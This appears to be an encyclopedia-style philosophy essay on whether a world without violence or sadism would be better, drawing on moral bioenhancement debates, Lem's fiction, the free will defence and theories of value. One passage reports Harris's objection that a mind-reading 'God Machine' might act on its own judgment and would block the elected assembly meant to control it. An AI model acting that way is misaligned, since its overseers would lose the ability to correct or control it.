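# Would a World of Pacifists Be Better? Violence, Lost Value and the Avoidance of Catastrophe

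## The question and the worlds it compares

Whether a world of pacifists would be better than the present one is a question in moral philosophy about the harm violence does and what, if anything, would be lost if it disappeared. In the thought experiment, every person suddenly loses the willingness to use violence and any pleasure in cruelty, but keeps their memories, ambitions and quarrels. Someone who could cause or prevent this change would have to decide whether to welcome it.

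No single text founded this question, but several debates bear on it. Philosophers of peace have argued over what kind of peace is worth having. Writers on moral enhancement, meaning the improvement of people's motives or conduct, often by drugs or brain stimulation, have argued over whether to weaken aggression. Writers on humanity's long-run future have compared good outcomes with cruel and lifeless ones. The ambition to engineer peaceable people is not new. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* gives the example of Delgado, a pioneer of brain stimulation, who thought that a "psycho-civilized society" would need to reduce violent tendencies by biomedical as well as educational means.

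### Violence, sadism and pacifism

Violence here means the intentional use or threat of physical force, against a person's will, that injures them or probably will. This definition leaves open whether the act is wrong. Andrew Fiala notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* that people often define violence as unjustified harm, even though just war theorists speak of justified violence. If violence meant unjustified harm, a world without it would be better almost by definition.

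The words "against a person's will" exclude martial sports and surgery when people consent to them. *Pacifism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives both as examples of rough physical treatment that a pacifist could accept, although many people would condemn the sports as part of a culture of violence. Force is also broader than violence. A nurse who holds a delirious patient's arms uses force without injuring anyone, and most pacifists accept that somebody has to restrain dangerous people.

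Sadism means wanting or enjoying another's suffering for its own sake. A robber who breaks a man's fingers to get the combination of a safe is violent, but he isn't a sadist if he would have been just as glad to get it by asking. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) argues that much of the cruelty of dictators is like the robber's, because crushing rivals keeps a ruler in power, whatever he would personally like. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want after learning the facts and reflecting at length.) Several readers disagreed, and one replied that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others for the sake of it.

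In *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023) distinguish direct sadism, which is enjoying pain that one inflicts, from vicarious sadism, which is enjoying pain that someone else inflicts. They cite a figure of around 7 per cent for mild, everyday sadism in student samples. The figure comes from questionnaires and may be too low, because few people like to admit to sadism.

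Violence and the enjoyment of it do not always go together. In one laboratory task, participants operated a machine that appeared to grind up live bugs. Lobbestael and colleagues report that participants whom the experimenters had led to dislike bugs killed more of them but did not enjoy it more. *Disentangling Counter-Empathy* describes a study that asked people separately how they felt about harm and whether they would inflict it. Scores for everyday sadism correlated at only 0.13 with pleasure at stories of emotional harm, but at 0.37 with willingness to do something similar (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The change in the thought experiment therefore has two parts, and a person could in principle undergo one without the other.

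Pacifism, in ordinary usage, is a commitment to peace and an opposition to war, and it comes in degrees. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell both considered themselves pacifists, yet both supported the war against Nazi Germany. Fiala calls this contingent pacifism, as opposed to absolute pacifism, which allows no exceptions. Here, a pacifist world is one in which no one is willing to use violence and no one enjoys cruelty. This is more demanding than most pacifism because it applies to everyone and concerns feelings as well as conduct. But it requires no doctrine, so people who had never thought of hitting anyone would qualify. The closest view in Fiala's survey is transformational pacifism, whose adherents want to change culture and sensibility until war seems like a relic of a less civilised past.

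### Three ways of becoming peaceful

People might give up violence because they come to think it wrong (conviction), because their desire for it fades (altered disposition), or because something stops them (constraint). All three can produce the same outward peace, but they are not equally attractive.

Gandhi had in mind nonviolence chosen out of conviction. In *The doctrine of the Sword*, he wrote that holding back counts as forgiveness only in someone who has the power to punish; a mouse hardly forgives the cat that tears it to pieces. On this view, a peace that exists only because people are unable to fight may bring comfort but has no moral merit.

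Altered disposition changes the feelings themselves. The philosopher Thomas Douglas calls feelings that interfere with good motives "counter-moral emotions", and *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* quotes two of his examples, aversion to certain racial groups and aggression. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2011) defends weakening such emotions by biomedical means in at least some cases, against the objection that this would always take away too much of people's freedom.

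Constraint prevents violence without changing people's feelings. Its purest example is the God Machine, an imaginary computer that reads every mind and, when someone is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, changes the decision without the person noticing. Persson and Savulescu, who invented the example, say in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) that such a device is not moral enhancement, because it does not improve anyone's motives. It also goes further than law, which takes away the freedom to kill but leaves the ability, so a person willing to risk punishment can still do it.

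How much this matters is disputed. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, cites several authors who question whether better behaviour is enough without better reasoning, insight or will. Persson and Savulescu respond to Gandhi's mouse by observing that a mechanism that never has to act does not change how a decent person decides. Someone who refrains from murder for good reasons, and would have done so without the mechanism, deserves the same credit with it in place. That seems right, but it applies only to people who did not need to be stopped.

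Suppose two boxers are fighting in a hall. Outside, a passer-by punches a man who is strangling a stranger, because nothing else will make him let go. In a flat nearby, someone is torturing a captive for pleasure.

If everyone becomes a convinced pacifist, the strangler and the torturer both stop, and the passer-by has nobody to hit. The boxers may carry on, since each has agreed to the blows, though stricter pacifists among them would quit. But the torturer may still want to torture, and a world of people suppressing such wishes is not yet pacifist in the full sense. Their conviction would have to change what they want as well. Martin Luther King Jr. asked for this when he wrote of overcoming the "internal violence" of hatred and anger.

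Altered disposition directly removes the desire to torture. It might also end boxing, even if nobody disapproved of the sport, because a fighter with no aggression may see no reason to fight, and spectators who came to see somebody hurt would stay at home. The worry here is what else the change might remove. In the LessWrong forum discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one participant hoped to be rid of the human need for someone to fear and hate. Another asked whether that meant also giving up special care for family, friends and lovers.

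The God Machine would stop the strangler and the torturer at the moment of decision, allow the boxing to continue, and leave everyone's desires unchanged. A law would do less, because the strangler could break it and the passer-by would still have to step in.

Pacifists and their critics also disagree about the passer-by's punch. Michael Allen Fox, whom Fiala quotes, defends a very strong pacifism and accepts that even military action to protect people from grave abuses of their rights cannot be justified. The bioethicist John Harris, by contrast, argues in a passage that *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* summarises that hurting someone may be a duty when it is the way to defend oneself or others. If everyone changes at once, this disagreement loses most of its practical importance because no stranglers remain, but it matters again as soon as one person escapes the change.

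### Five worlds and two comparisons

The pacifist world must be compared with four others. The numbers in the table are invented and are there only to make these comparisons easier to follow. In particular, ranking the pacifist world above the violent one relies on an assumption that still needs an argument.

| World | What it is | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Best world | The most valuable world people could realistically reach, whatever it turns out to contain | 100 |
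| Pacifist world | No one is willing to use violence and no one enjoys cruelty | 80 |
| Violent world | A recognisably human world, like ours, with both violence and much that is good | 60 |
| Empty world | Nothing of value or disvalue, through extinction or because what remains does not matter | 0 |
| Cruel world | So much deliberate suffering that it may be worse than an empty world | −50 |

We can compare the pacifist world with the violent world, to ask whether the change would be an improvement, or with the best world, to ask whether people could have done better still. These comparisons are easy to confuse, but the pacifist world can be better than the violent world and still worse than the best one. Similarly, a patient who loses a leg to stop an infection is better off than one who dies of it and worse off than one cured by a drug. Pointing to something valuable that pacifists would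 lack therefore shows, at most, that their world falls short of the best, not that anyone should prefer the world with the torturer in it.

A pacifist world could also fall short of the best world for reasons unrelated to pacifism. People who never strike each other can still lie, cheat, neglect their children and maintain unjust institutions. Peace researchers distinguish negative peace, the absence of violence, from positive peace, which includes cooperation and human flourishing, and a pacifist world guarantees only negative peace. These defects would not count against the change to pacifism, since the violent world has them too. The relevant loss is whatever disappears because people no longer commit violence or have a taste for it. There might be no such loss, and the best world may be pacifist.

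The bottom of the table is also contested. Habryka argues that a future shaped by the considered wishes of even a bad ruler would very likely be much better than an empty one. One commenter, Thane Ruthenis, rates a future under such a ruler as worse than extinction.

### Value, probability and catastrophe

Describing what a world would lose requires distinguishing two kinds of value. A thing has intrinsic value if it is good in itself, and instrumental value if it is good because of what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. We can then ask what is good about pleasure. At some point the only answer is that something just is good, which means it has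 intrinsic value.

G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who did much to start the modern discussion of intrinsic value, proposed imagining a thing existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. The passer-by's punch does badly on this test because it was good only for saving a life, and in a world without attackers it would not be needed. Most arguments in favour of violence are of this kind, so a change that removed the threats along with the violence would lose much less of value than it first appears. We could still lose anything intrinsically good that depends on violence or on the temper behind it.

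Philosophers disagree about what is intrinsically good. William Frankena's list, one of the longest, includes peace and security, but also freedom, achievement, and adventure and novelty. Many pacifists hold that peace is good in itself, apart from the prosperity it may bring. Someone who accepts Frankena's whole list can agree with them and still think a peaceful world might have too little of something else on it.

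Nobody can be sure which world a choice will lead to, so the comparison also needs expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Using the numbers in the table, suppose that people can either accept a pacifist world that is certain to last, worth 80, or refuse it and try for the best world, worth 100. If the attempt has a 70 per cent chance of success and otherwise ends in an empty world, its expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. The pacifist world is then the better choice, even though it is not the best world. The attempt becomes the better choice only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. If failure led to a cruel world instead, the attempt with a 70 per cent chance of success would be worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55, which is less than even the violent world is worth.

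Outcomes like these connect the subject to existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or by confining people permanently to a poor future.

The case for welcoming the change begins with the harm to victims. Persson and Savulescu argue that any good in the freedom to commit an atrocity is negligible compared with that harm. Harris denies that everyone is much better off without evil. The change might remove liberty or courage along with cruelty, make life dull, and leave everyone defenceless against even one person it missed.

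The choice between these worlds depends on what people would lose along with violence, whether a world in which nobody fights would last, and what would happen if the world did not become pacifist. That alternative can reverse the choice, because the same pacifist world would disappoint people who could have had the best world but save people who were heading for an empty one.

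## Thought experiments about abolishing violence

Writers have often imagined a world without violence and looked for what seems wrong with it, to find out what else people would lose. Most complain that life there would be dull or that the people would not be free. Readers who share a complaint learn something about what they value. But they may be missing something other than violence, because these imagined worlds usually lack many other things too.

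### Life without struggle

In the 1890s the American philosopher and psychologist William James visited Chautauqua, a summer resort and school beside a lake in New York State. He went for a day but was so enchanted that he stayed for a week. The place had culture, kindness and equality, and no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. Yet when he left he was astonished to feel relieved, and he found himself longing for something savage, even something as terrible as a massacre, to restore the balance.

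In his lecture "What Makes a Life Significant", William James said that the peaceful community at Chautauqua lacked danger and strain. Good had won so completely there that no trace of the fight remained, and he feared that the whole civilised world was going the same way. Then, from the train to Buffalo, he saw a workman high on an iron construction and realised that he had been looking for heroism only in battles and romances. Miners, firemen and the crews of freight trains needed courage every day. But James did not think hardship alone was enough to make a life significant. He quoted a man who had joined a gang of unskilled labourers and found their lives barren, and suggested that they lacked an ideal to work for.

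James's relief on leaving Chautauqua is weak evidence against a pacifist world, because Chautauqua lacked dangerous work as well as violence, and its visitors were on holiday. The workman on the girder could live in a pacifist world, and he would still need courage because he might fall.

War is a harder case, because it demands sacrifices from a whole community at once. In *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910), James called himself a pacifist but complained that other pacifists did not understand what attracted people to war. He argued that their opponents already knew war was horrible and expensive, but feared a "sheep's paradise" in which people went soft. In his view, they could not bear to imagine a future in which force never again decided the fate of nations quickly and thrillingly, or one in which people's capacity for extreme effort went unused. More descriptions of the horrors would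 not persuade them, because the horrors were part of the fascination.

James agreed with much of this. He called the martial virtues, among them fearlessness, contempt of softness and the surrender of private interest, "absolute and permanent human goods", although people had first acquired them through war. To develop them without war, he proposed replacing military service with some years in an army against nature, in which the young would work in coal mines, on fishing fleets in December, on roads and tunnels, or at washing dishes. The rich would share hardships they had always left to others. James hoped this would produce "toughness without callousness". Priests and doctors already learned a similar discipline without fighting.

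If war is valuable only as a means to hardihood, then a good substitute would remove the reason for keeping it. But James did not show that his substitute would work. He admitted that only war had so far disciplined a whole community, and he thought war would continue until somebody organised an equivalent. Conscripts sent to wash dishes might come back resentful rather than public-spirited. His list of martial virtues also includes obedience to command, which is hard to accept as a permanent good. As Douglas points out, the hierarchy of Nazi Germany made it easy for ordinary people to contribute to mass murder.

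In the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's novel *Return from the Stars* (1961), the astronaut Hal Bregg comes home after ten years in space to find that 127 years have passed on Earth and that everyone now undergoes a compulsory treatment called betrization. *Betryzacja i etykosfera* (Kobiela, 2022), a philosophical study of Lem's fiction, collects the novel's figures for the treatment's effects. Enzymes acting on the developing forebrain reduce aggressive drives by 80 to 88 per cent and stop people from associating aggression with pleasant feelings, but leave intelligence and personality unchanged. Treated people do not kill, because it never occurs to them. Only 18 per cent could even pretend to murder a dummy, and only if they were completely certain that it was a dummy. But betrization also reduces people's readiness to risk their own lives, by 87 per cent on average.

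Bregg hates the world he finds. People have lost the urge for discovery that sent him to the stars, according to EBSCO's *Return from the Stars by Stanisław Lem*, and Publishers Weekly's *Return from the Stars* describes a nearly emotionless population that avoids even sports. An old doctor tells him, "Everything is now lukewarm" (quoted in Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*). Bregg comes to see removing the killer in man as a mutilation.

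Kobiela argues that the novel's most doubtful assumption is that aggression and risk-taking have to disappear together. A more precise treatment might remove aggression and leave risk-taking. In the novel, the benefits come from the end of aggression, while most of what seems wrong with the society comes from the end of risk. Other inventions, such as the control of gravity, have changed life too, so a reader can't tell how much of the dullness is due to betrization. Lem still found the idea interesting but said in a comment on Lem.pl that he had slightly oversimplified it.

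Bregg is also a poor judge of what the world has lost. Publishers Weekly notes that he abducts a married woman, Eri, who is too passive to fight back. The abduction is a good argument for giving him the treatment he calls a mutilation, but Eri's helplessness is a real drawback of treating everybody except one person.

Readers may also judge peaceful worlds unfairly because they meet them in stories. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this in an essay on why nobody seems to want to live in any fictional utopia. Stories need conflict, and one in which everything goes right is almost painful to read. But a life can be good without making a good story. Most people are rarely in mortal danger, and they don't find their lives emptier for it. Yudkowsky also suggested that people can feel pain much more intensely than pleasure, which may be why the greatest stories are so often tragedies.

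He preferred a world with some pain to one with none. People would still break their legs and have their hearts broken, but nothing would destroy them as people, the way torture and child abuse can. He admitted that he might prefer this world only because it was the smaller change, and that he had not lived in both worlds.

In his story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), humans must decide whether to resist aliens who want to abolish human suffering. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious, and regard this as the foundation of morality. The Superhappies have abolished their own suffering and cannot tolerate anyone else's, so they propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their children only before they became conscious, and humans would lose pain and embarrassment. In return, humans and Superhappies would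 also start eating unconscious babies. The Superhappies are strong enough to impose this. In one ending, humanity undergoes the change. In the other, humans blow up a star, killing about 15 billion people, to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity.

Some readers thought that the change was not nearly bad enough to justify so many deaths. Others shared the wish to refuse it, but they could have been objecting to the threat that came with the offer, the loss of grief and heartbreak as well as toothache, or the eating of babies. None of these is part of becoming pacifist. People in a pacifist world would still fail exams, lose their parents and fall in love with someone who did not love them. Violence matters in the story mainly because humans use it to keep their pain.

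### The freedom to do wrong

Someone who accepts that a peaceful life could be full of danger and grief may still object that people who cannot do wrong are not free. Philosophers of religion have long debated this, because the value of freedom might explain why a good and all-powerful God would allow murder.

J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955) that the value of freedom does not explain why anybody chooses badly. If a person can freely choose the good on one occasion, there is no contradiction in the same person doing so on every occasion. An all-powerful God can bring about anything that involves no contradiction, so God could have made people who were free and who always chose well.

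Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher, replied to Mackie in *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974) that some things are possible although even God cannot bring them about. Suppose that a certain mayor would take a bribe if left free to decide. He could refuse it, so a world in which he freely refuses is possible. But God cannot create that world, because the mayor takes the bribe if God leaves him free, and he does not refuse freely if God makes him refuse. Perhaps every person God could have created would likewise do at least one wrong thing if left free. Plantinga called this condition transworld depravity. He only had to show that it was possible, not that people actually suffer from it, because Mackie had accused believers of contradicting themselves.

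They also disagreed about what freedom is. Mackie thought a caused choice could still be free if it came from the person's own character. Plantinga thought that nothing before a free choice could determine it. In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), Mackie added that he could not see why, before any people existed, an all-powerful God would have to accept facts about what they would do.

Neither gives a reason to think that free people need violence. Plantinga argues that there are limits to what a creator can guarantee, but he accepts that people could all freely do right. Even if everyone does go wrong at least once, the wrong might be a bribe or a broken promise, so the world could still be pacifist. The argument does suggest that nobody can guarantee universal nonviolence while leaving the choice to each person.

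In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), the British philosopher of religion John Hick imagined a world in which people could make bad choices but could not hurt anyone. A murderer's knife would turn to paper and his bullets to thin air, a robbed bank's safe would refill, and a climber who slipped would float gently to the ground. Since nature would have to keep adjusting itself, there would be no fixed laws for scientists to discover. Nobody would need to work. No action would count as wrong, because none could do any harm. Hick believed that people develop good characters by meeting real difficulties, a process he called soul-making, and thought this world would be the worst possible place for it.

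Hick's thought experiment removed far more than violence. In a pacifist world, a climber who slips still breaks her leg, and somebody still has to carry her down the mountain. Science works as usual, and people can do each other serious harm by lying or driving carelessly. Even if compassion and courage need evils to respond to, plenty would remain.

Lem later described a world rather like Hick's in his novel *Observation on the Spot* (1982). The inhabitants of a distant country live among swarms of invisible devices that prevent all physical harm, an environment Lem called an ethicosphere. An official invites the traveller Ijon Tichy to slap him. When Tichy swings his arm, his sleeve goes as stiff as a metal pipe. He takes off his jacket and shirt and tries again, but the floor turns slippery and he falls.

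In the interview *Lem's Vision* (Academia, 2017), the literary scholar Jerzy Jarzębski recalls a scene from Lem's novel in which children try to torment a smaller boy in a sandpit. The sand they throw never reaches his face, and their toy spade falls apart when they try to hit him with it, so they go home snivelling while he carries on playing. Jarzębski thinks this safety has a drawback, because the bullies are left alone with their ill will and have no way to release it. As Kobiela notes, adults in the novel take trips to a neighbouring country without the devices that protect the boy. Some of them also kidnap Tichy and try to kill him, since the devices are not adapted to visitors from other planets.

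In the novel, a computer simulating the philosopher Bertrand Russell compares the ethicosphere to a vast number of little prisons. That seems too strong. Kobiela replies that a prison takes away people's liberty, whereas the ethicosphere only makes their attempts to harm others fail. Another character says that people who are very unhappy unless others suffer will just have to be unhappy. From the smaller boy's point of view, this is a reasonable answer. Lem did not think anyone could decide in the abstract whether such protection was worth having.

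The God Machine, Persson and Savulescu's mind-reading computer, acts earlier than the ethicosphere, changing the decision rather than blocking the attempt. It ignores petty theft, since Persson and Savulescu regard any interference with freedom as bad in itself and justified only if it prevents something worse.

John Harris finds the machine horrific. He makes his main objection in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), borrowing a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which God says he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". For Harris, freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. He thinks people choose well only if they could have chosen badly: "There is no virtue in doing what you must." Education and law leave that choice open, since they only give people reasons not to do wrong.

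Persson and Savulescu respond with the example of a man who stays in a room because he wants to, unaware that somebody has locked the door. His reasons are the same as they would have been if the door had been open, so he stays freely. On their view, a decent person under the God Machine is in the same position.

In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) offers counterexamples. If an official secretly cancels your passport, you have lost something even if you never try to travel. Or suppose a dying man keeps painkillers so that he can end his life if it becomes unbearable, and the machine replaces them with sugar pills. He may die naturally without ever reaching for them, but he was not as free as he thought. These examples make a persuasive case that an option can matter to people who never use it, but they all concern options worth having. People have good reasons to want to be able to travel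 or escape unbearable pain. It is much harder to say what a decent person loses when torturing someone is no longer an option.

Others would accept some loss of freedom in return for better conduct. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who thinks that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom", because moral behaviour also matters, however free it is. Bronstein, another author in the review, doubts that moral perfection would be worth losing so much human autonomy.

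Harris also worries that people under the machine could not learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from tax evasion, and that some lessons harm the victims too much. They quote Ivan Karamazov, a character in Dostoevsky's novel, who describes parents abusing their small daughter and asks why anyone needs to know good and evil if a child must suffer so much for it. Ivan's example shifts the focus from the person who chooses, who is Harris's concern, to the child. If freedom to commit atrocities has value, it is odd that the torturer should enjoy it while the child suffers for it.

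Harris's objection about who would control the machine is stronger. He argues that any machine able to make such judgements would have to think for itself, and that it might conclude that sight leads people into temptation and arrange for all future children to be born blind. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine's rules. But they would permanently forbid some acts, such as torturing innocent people, and have the machine stop assembly members who tried to permit them, so the machine would control the people who were supposed to control it. They reply that billions of people are content to believe in a God who also knows everyone's thoughts, and who allows atrocities as well. This may embarrass some of the machine's critics, but it does not make the machine safer.

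### Conviction, disposition and constraint

How strongly these objections count against a pacifist world depends on how people became peaceful. They are most serious when people are only prevented from acting violently. The ethicosphere and the God Machine can both leave the wish to hurt people in place, and *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that someone who loses only the freedom to act might keep all their immoral motives. Such a world is not fully pacifist, so a critic of the God Machine can consistently welcome a pacifist world.

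Changing a person's dispositions does not stop them from doing what they want. Once the torturer in the flat has lost his taste for torture, he no longer has a desire that a machine would need to block. Persson and Savulescu quote a passage in which Harris proposes making men more like women and says there is no reason to think women are less free than men. If women are on average less violent than men and equally free, then reducing a person's inclination to violence need not reduce their freedom.

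Harris had explored a stranger version in *The Value of Life* (1985), which he later quoted at length. He imagined feminists who set out to create an all-female society because they believed men were more aggressive and intolerant. This would avoid tampering with anyone's psychology, since everybody already knows what women are like, but it would also remove half of humanity's present variety. Readers who recoil from the idea may do so simply because they want men to exist.

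Harris worries that altering dispositions directly might remove good feelings along with the bad ones. He asked what love would be like without some aggression towards anything that threatened the people one loves. In 2010 he added the philosopher Peter Strawson's point that strong feelings against other people can be an essential part of valuable attitudes. Someone who felt no strong aversion to her brother's torturer would seem to have lost part of her moral sense. Harris says he would welcome a treatment precise enough to spare the good feelings, but he doubts there will ever be one.

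This is a better objection to betrization than the loss of freedom is. Still, a person can feel aversion without being willing to injure anyone. The sister can hate what the torturer did, refuse to forgive him and help to lock him up without hitting him. A treatment that left her unmoved would remove more than is needed to make her a pacifist. A thought experiment can't show whether any real treatment could remove the urge to strike cruel people without also removing the hatred of cruelty, because that depends on human psychology.

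Lem's state treats everyone, with or without their consent, but people might also choose to change themselves. Douglas gives the example of a sex offender who is capable of behaving well but repeatedly gives in to his desires. Unless he can be confident of resisting them from now on, he ought to take steps to weaken them. If he decides to take a drug to do this, he uses his freedom to make himself less likely to do wrong. Compulsory treatment would wrong people who did not want it, but that would be an objection to how the pacifist world came about, and their grandchildren, who had grown up peaceful, might have nothing to complain about.

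Few of these criticisms apply to people who are pacifists by conviction. They are free to do wrong and choose not to, as Harris requires. They can still climb mountains, explore space and hate injustice. But conviction is unreliable, because some people would never be persuaded and others would change their minds under pressure. This is one reason why Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, do not want to rely on moral education alone now that people have the means to wipe out life on Earth.

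### Removing only violence

Most of these imagined worlds lose risk, pain or choice along with violence. To find out what readers think about violence, we need versions in which only violence is missing.

| Case | What else disappears | A version that removes only violence |
|---|---|---|
| James's Chautauqua | Dangerous work, hardship and strain | A town with steelworkers, lifeboat crews and bitter elections, but no assaults |
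| *Return from the Stars* | Risk-taking and the urge to explore | A treatment that leaves people as daring as before |
| *Three Worlds Collide* | Pain, embarrassment and the right to refuse | Aliens who offer to remove only the willingness to hurt others |
| Hick's harmless world | Accidents, work and fixed laws of nature | A world in which climbers fall but nobody pushes them |
| The God Machine | The ability to choose grave wrongs | People who never want to commit them |

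The worlds in the last column are far less disturbing. A town where people risk their lives at sea and shout at each other in council meetings, but never physically fight, does not seem dull or unfree, and many people would consider it a good place to live.

A defender of Lem could object that the peaceful explorers in the last column are as unreal as Hick's floating climbers, because if daring and aggression come from the same source in the brain, no treatment could remove one and leave the other. That may be so, but the defender is then no longer arguing that violence itself is worth keeping. Violence becomes an unfortunate accompaniment of daring, which is worth keeping, and anyone who found a way to separate the two ought to use it.

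Some readers will still feel that a world without battles would lack something, even if it had blizzards and shipwrecks. James wrote that the possibility of violent death was "the soul of all romance". Pacifists could still read the *Iliad*, but they might understand it less well each century, much as modern readers have trouble with characters who fear the anger of Poseidon. This would be a loss, but a far smaller one than that suffered by people who die in battles.

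### Would pacifists want violence back?

People who object to a change are often just attached to what they have. Economists and psychologists call this status quo bias. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect it, thinking mainly of people who opposed making humans more intelligent. When someone says that increasing something would be bad, Bostrom and Ord suggest asking whether reducing it would also be bad. Someone who says yes is claiming that the present amount is about right, and should explain why. If they don't, we may suspect that they prefer that amount only because it is the present one.

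Few people want more murders. Someone who also thinks it would be bad for violence to disappear must believe that the best amount lies somewhere between none and the present level. There might be a reason for this, but it would be a strange coincidence if the present level happened to be exactly right.

Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test, which we can adapt to violence. Suppose a pollutant gets into the water and would make everyone more violent, but the authorities add a harmless substance that cancels its effect, so the number of assaults stays the same. Years later the pollutant disappears. If the authorities keep adding the substance, people will become more peaceful than ever. Anyone who thinks less violence would be worse should now demand that the authorities stop, to keep the number of assaults from falling, but hardly anybody would demand this.

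James came close to this kind of test long before, at the start of *The Moral Equivalent of War*. He asked whether Americans would vote to erase their Civil War and put a peaceful transition in its place. He thought hardly anyone would, because the war's memories and ideals had become a sacred possession. Yet he thought nobody would vote to start another civil war to gain a similar possession. James called this pair of attitudes paradoxical. If the memories were worth the bloodshed, a second war should be worth it too. Status quo bias would explain the attitudes, but so would loyalty to the dead, which is not obviously a mistake. In either case, people's reluctance to erase the war gives them no reason to fight another.

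Suppose that people already live in a pacifist world, which still has lifeboat crews, quarrels and broken hearts. Someone proposes to introduce violence by making a few of them enjoy hurting others and the rest willing to fight. The proposer promises better war poetry, stronger discipline and more occasions for heroism. The residents would surely ask who the victims would be. Introducing cruelty would be an absurd way to make their lives harder or to make them more curious. If they thought their lives too soft, they could take up James's army against nature, and if they had become incurious, they would want a cure for that.

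The residents would have a better reason to accept a willingness to fight if somebody threatened them. A population unable to resist an attacker like Bregg might want at least some members who could. But this would justify only as much violence as defence required. It would not give the residents a reason to want sadism, and it would no longer apply once the threat was gone.

A critic may say that the residents are biased too. They have never wanted to fight, so they can't know what they are missing, just as Harris's blind children would not miss the colours they had never seen. This is a fair point. The residents' contentment proves little, so we have to ask whether they have good reasons. We can easily say what the blind children lack, and we could explain to them that sight would let them find their way, recognise faces and enjoy paintings. The critic has to find something equally valuable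 that only violence provides, and it can't be danger or freedom, since the residents have both.

Bostrom and Ord accept that some objections survive their test. Evolution may have adjusted a trait to fit others that depend on it. If aggression contributes to persistence or to love, as Harris fears, removing it could do unforeseen damage. A change may also carry risks that its supporters cannot measure. Betrization might be hard to reverse, because although doctors would only have to stop treating children, the adults making that decision would be horrified by the thought of raising killers. A mistake might therefore last a very long time. Finally, a change that is good for later generations may be bad for people alive now. A man who regards his fierceness as part of who he is could reasonably feel that the treatment had replaced him with someone else.

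The transition would also bring difficulties. A sudden change would put soldiers out of work and deprive police forces, prisons and treaties of much of their purpose. People who had built friendships or a sense of honour on fighting would have to find another basis for them. Some would end up like Bregg, strangers in a world that no longer valued what they were good at. A gradual change would be gentler, but for a generation or more the peaceful would have to live beside people who were still willing to hurt them.

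The losses from the transition count against making the change, but they do not make the violent world a better place to live, and people already living in a pacifist world would not bear them. They also occur only once, while the benefits continue. In the earlier table of invented values, the pacifist world scored 80 and the violent world 60. If those were the values of each generation's life, the benefits would outweigh a transition loss of 50 during the third generation. They would never do so if invaders, or a few people whom the change had missed, destroyed the peace after one generation.

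## Theories of value: cruelty, compassion and courage

A pacifist world can still contain danger, grief and the freedom to do wrong, so a critic who thinks it would lack something valuable has to point to something else. Without violence, people would have no use for the skills they develop in fighting, and some would lose the pleasure they take in cruelty. Nobody would feel compassion for a new victim of assault or show courage against an attacker. A peaceful world can do without these things if they are valuable only because of what they lead to, but the loss is deeper if any of them is good in itself.

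Perfectionists, who think that excellences such as knowledge and achievement are intrinsically good, can make a case for the value of fighting skills. Thomas Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, explains that writers on achievement often give the highest value to complex goals that involve many people, take a long time and require many smaller goals. Military campaigns fit this description, but so do campaigns to eradicate a disease, so pacifists could achieve just as much, though in one field fewer. Perfectionists who think a society does best when it excels in a wide variety of fields may regret that. But people have let other demanding skills, such as flint-knapping, die out, and few regret the loss. Nietzsche, who thought that humans fundamentally exercise a will to power, might have considered the loss of fighting skills more serious, although politicians and chess players exercise theirs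 without violence.

### A universe with one sadist

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is intrinsically good and only pain intrinsically bad. Longer and more intense pleasures count for more, but it makes no difference what a pleasure is about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the torturer in the flat causes pain worth −10 and gets pleasure worth +3, for a hedonist total of −7. If he did the same things without enjoying them, the total would be −10, so a hedonist has to say that his enjoyment improves matters. Hurka objects that the torturer's enjoyment makes matters worse, because compassion is good and sadism is bad.

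A total of −7 is still a good reason to stop the torturer. But if a thousand spectators each got +1 of pleasure from watching, the hedonist total would be well above zero. Some hedonists give extra weight to very intense pain, but unless that weight is infinite, the pleasure of a large enough crowd can still outweigh the pain. A better reply is that the crowd might have enjoyed a chariot race just as much.

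To judge the pleasure apart from the pain, we need a case without victims. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, described one in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). A universe's only conscious being falsely believes that others exist and are in terrible torment, and this delights him. Smart compared this universe with an empty one, and with one whose only inhabitant has the same false beliefs but is grieved by the imagined suffering. He preferred the universe with the deluded sadist, because the sadist is happy and has nobody to hurt.

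G. E. Moore had taken the opposite view. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he imagined a universe of minds that would only ever think of cruelty, and he judged it far worse than no universe at all. He expected readers to object that they were really condemning the victims' pain. He replied that things get worse if the pain stays the same and the delight in it grows. He also found cruelty equally odious whether the pain was real or imaginary.

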